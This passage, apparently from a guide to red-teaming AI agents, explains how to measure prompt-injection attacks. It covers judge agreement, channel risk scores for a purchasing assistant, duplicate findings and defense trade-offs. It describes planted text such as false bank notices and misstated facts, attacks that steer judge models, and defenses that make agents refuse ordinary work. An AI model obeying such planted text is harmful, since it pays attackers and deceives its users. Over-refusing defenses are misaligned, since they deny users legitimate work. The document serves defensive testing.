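|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: attack worked | 36 | 15 | 51 |
| Judge: attack failed | 24 | 140 | 164 |
| Total | 60 | 155 | 215 |

The judge agreed with the people in 176 of 215 runs, or 81.9 percent. That sounds good, but most attacks failed, so a judge that always answered "failed" would have agreed 72 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

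kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge and the people would agree if each kept their totals of "worked" and "failed" answers but gave the answers in random order.

- Both say "worked": 51/215 × 60/215 = 6.6%
- Both say "failed": 164/215 × 155/215 = 55.0%
- Chance agreement: 61.6%

Kappa is therefore (0.819 − 0.616) / (1 − 0.616) = 0.53. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The judge that always answers "failed" scores 0.

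The judge missed 24 of the 60 attacks that worked (40 percent), and 15 of the 51 attacks it reported as successful had failed (29 percent). A majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better. It missed about 5 percent of the successful attacks, and about 7 percent of those it reported were false alarms. Kappa between the panel and the human annotators' majority view was 0.92, compared with 0.85 between pairs of annotators. The higher figure doesn't mean that the panel judges better than a person, because the majority view evens out individual annotators' mistakes.

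Nguyen and colleagues chose 100 of the 219 runs because the three judges had disagreed about them. These runs are harder to judge than ordinary ones, so the single judge's real error rates are probably lower. The single judge is still unreliable. When the researchers ran it again on 388 runs, it gave the same answer only 90.2 percent of the time.

False alarms matter most when successful attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 plants work, and a judge finds 6 of them but wrongly reports 5 percent of the other 990 as successes. The judge would report about 56 successes, only 6 of them real, and the team would conclude that the attacks work more than five times as often as they do. A person should therefore check every reported success and a random sample of the reported failures.

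The judge also reads the planted text, which could steer the judge just as it steers the agent. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) avoided model judges for a security game because players could have attacked the judge instead of meeting the goal. *Beyond Instruction Override* limits this risk by giving its judge very little to read. A program checks any value it can, such as an amount or a recipient. For free text, the judge sees only the relevant field, such as the body of a sent email, and answers one yes-or-no question three times. These scores agreed with human annotators on 173 of 178 judgments.

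The false bank notice suits this division of work. A program can find every payment to the test account in the log of tool calls, including any that the assistant later cancelled. It can also search the assistant's notes for the account number. A panel of models can then separate "resisted" from "no visible effect", and a mistake between those two labels doesn't change the end-to-end rate.

### Combining the channels

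Once the team has tested several channels, the firm will want to know how they compare. In their attack-surface formula, Manadhata and Wing had to set the probability of a successful attack to 1 for every opening. A plant-and-wait test measures something close to that probability. The team can therefore use

channel score = end-to-end rate × damage

and add up the scores of the tested channels.

This score is a proposal, though parts of it have precedents. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) measures how often attacks compromised that agent, and defines both an average risk across models and the risk with the most vulnerable model. *MATRA* similarly considers both the easiest path and the total exposure, but it uses expert ratings, which its developers suggest red teaming data could improve. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) combines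 an attacker's costs with the damage and the probability of success at each step.

The table below applies the proposal to the purchasing assistant, using invented results. The tested harm is a payment to the wrong account, which has a damage value of 4 in every channel because the payment tool is always available.

| Channel | Plants | Read | Paid | End-to-end rate | Score | Cost of one write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
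| Incoming mail | 60 | 24 | 6 | 10% | 0.40 | $10 |
| Calendar invitations | 50 | 10 | 4 | 8% | 0.32 | $10 |
| Shared drive | 40 | 20 | 8 | 20% | 0.80 | Nothing for staff, $1,500 for an outsider |
| Supplier portal | 40 | 16 | 0 | 0%, at most about 7% | 0, at most about 0.29 | Nothing for suppliers, $2,000 for an outsider |
| User requests | Not tested | | | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing for staff, $1,500 for an outsider |
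| Web search results | Not tested | | | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing for a review, $200 for a page |
| Tool descriptions | Not tested | | | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing for the provider, unknown for others |
| Its own memory | Counted under the channel where the text entered | | | | | Same as that channel |

The expected damage across the four tested channels totals 1.52, and the worst single channel is the shared drive, at 0.80. The firm needs both numbers, because a sum can make many small openings look worse than one very dangerous one. The total assumes an attacker makes one attempt in each tested channel, with attacks as good as the team's, so a more skilled attacker could do more damage.

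The three untested channels could each score anything from 0 to 4, so the total for the whole assistant lies between 1.52 and 13.52. The upper figure is based on the old assumption that every attack works. If the team entered zeros for these channels instead of a range, the firm could keep its score low by testing less.

Memory has no score of its own because the assistant's notes come from text in other channels. If a false notice arrives by mail, becomes a note and causes a payment a week later, the team counts the payment under mail. Counting it under memory as well would inflate the total.

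The formula leaves out the cost of writing to a channel because staff can write to the drive for free, and damage can't be divided by zero. Many of the costs are also guesses, while the rates are measured. Listing the costs beside the scores lets the firm see that the worst tested channel is the drive if it fears a dishonest employee, and incoming mail if it fears an outsider with less than $1,500 to spend.

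The total isn't the probability of a successful attack. If the four attempts are independent, the chance that at least one leads to a false payment is

1 − (0.90 × 0.92 × 0.80 × 1) = 34%

Jamshidi and colleagues found a similar build-up across agents. One agent had a 24 percent chance of being compromised. With seven agents, any of which could trigger an action, the chance was 86 percent. It would have been 85 percent if the agents were independent. The assistant's channels may be less independent because one model reads them all. If the mail and calendar attacks worked only when the drive attack also worked, the chance of at least one attack working would be 20 percent instead of 34.

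### Counting the same attack many times

A red team that reports hundreds of successful attacks may have found only a few weaknesses. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes an experiment by He, Wang and colleagues (2026, *PIPETTE*) in which a larger collection of attacks led to a weaker defense. The experiment compared two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, each of which attacked small language models in 560 practice tasks. The researchers then retrained the models to resist the successful attacks and tested them with three kinds of attack not used in the retraining.

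Against the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith looked much better than RL-Hammer. It succeeded at least once in 68.75 percent of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39 percent and collected 4,282. But after retraining by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, the model trained on RL-Hammer's attacks was more resistant. The most effective new attack against it succeeded in 27.5 percent of test tasks, compared with 47.5 percent for the model trained on PISmith's attacks.

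The larger collection led to the weaker defense in three of the four combinations of model and training method, but the evidence is limited because there were only 40 test tasks. The difference in the main comparison was 19 tasks against 11, which could still be chance. The other two differences in the same direction were two tasks and one task, and the fourth combination differed by one task in the opposite direction. Zorz adds that the researchers had picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded in them on an unprotected model, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use.

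The proposed explanation, that a tool tends to reuse a trick once it works, is more useful to a red team than the percentages. One such trick is to claim that the user's task is already finished. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy such a measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

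To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, reduced the descriptions to a set of basic strategies, and measured how well these strategies explained attacks from another source. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving early. Their own tool, PIPETTE, which gets an extra reward for strategies it hasn't used before, reached about 0.60. These results support the explanation but don't prove it, because the experiment doesn't isolate repetition as the cause of the weaker defense.

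A firm can also overrate a defense by testing it with only one kind of attack. *Beyond Instruction Override* used six kinds of claim to get the same harmful result, and tested them with and without a filter that removes suspicious text before the agent reads it. The examples come from the refund dispute.

| What the planted text misstates | Example | No defense | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
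| The goal | An order to pay the larger refund | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | A policy that adds repair costs to refunds | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | A warning that a smaller refund will trigger a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available actions | A claim that the system can't process a smaller amount | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a figure | A claim that the displayed amount leaves out repairs | 12.4% | 9.5% |
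| The current facts | A statement that the authorized refund is the larger amount | 18.6% | 12.1% |

Without the filter, the difference between orders and false facts could be chance. With it, false facts succeeded about five times as often as orders, a difference too large to be chance. A team that planted a thousand rewordings of an order would have concluded that the filter stops nearly everything. The false bank notice belongs in the last row, where the filter did worst.

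The red team should therefore report the number of successes and the number of distinct weaknesses separately. It can count two successes as one finding if the same fix would stop both. Suppose five of the six false payments came from different wordings of the claim that a supplier had changed banks, and the sixth from a fake message in the finance director's name. Checking each account against the supplier list might stop all six, which would make them one finding. The LivePI attacks through group chat also count as one finding, however many succeeded, because they all relied on the same wrong label.

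### Defenses that stop ordinary work

An assistant that refuses every payment would get a perfect score on all these tests. Real defenses can also refuse too much, though to a lesser degree. The results below, from *Beyond Instruction Override*, are averages over five models.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 98.5% |
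| Filter for suspicious text | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| ARGUS | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Judged by attack success alone, CaMeL is clearly the best defense, but its agents completed only about one ordinary task in seven. CaMeL might do better elsewhere, because the researchers wrote its rules for this benchmark themselves and many of the benchmark's tasks require the agent to look up values in outside text. Still, a firm that saw only the middle column would choose a defense that made its agent almost useless for this kind of work.

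Retraining can also reduce the share of ordinary tasks a model completes. In experiments by He and colleagues, an unprotected Llama model with 8 billion parameters completed 40.2 percent of ordinary tasks. After the researchers trained it to copy correct actions in the presence of RL-Hammer's attacks, it completed 15.5 percent. They suggest that such training can teach a model to give up whenever ordinary text sounds like an instruction. Their own method avoided this drop with Qwen3-4B, which completed 61.9 percent of ordinary tasks before training and 65.0 percent after.

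The red team can measure how much a fix disrupts ordinary work by running the same tasks in the arm without a plant before and after the fix. Suppose a new filter lowers the end-to-end rate for mail from 10 to 2 percent, but the number of ordinary tasks the assistant completes also falls, from 380 of 400 to 300. The firm has to weigh the prevented payments against 80 more tasks that its staff must do by hand. For defenses that hide tools, *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* has a more specific measure, the number of tasks that fail because the agent never saw a tool it needed and could have had permission to use. This lets the team separate tasks that the defense blocked from tasks that the assistant would have failed anyway.

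The team should also check how often the assistant finishes the user's task while under attack, but a high completion rate doesn't show that the assistant is safe. In INFUSE, GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3 percent of attacked runs, although the judge found that attacks had succeeded in 26.3 percent. GPT-5 often did what the attacker wanted as well as the user's task, so a user who checked only the finished work would have seen nothing wrong.
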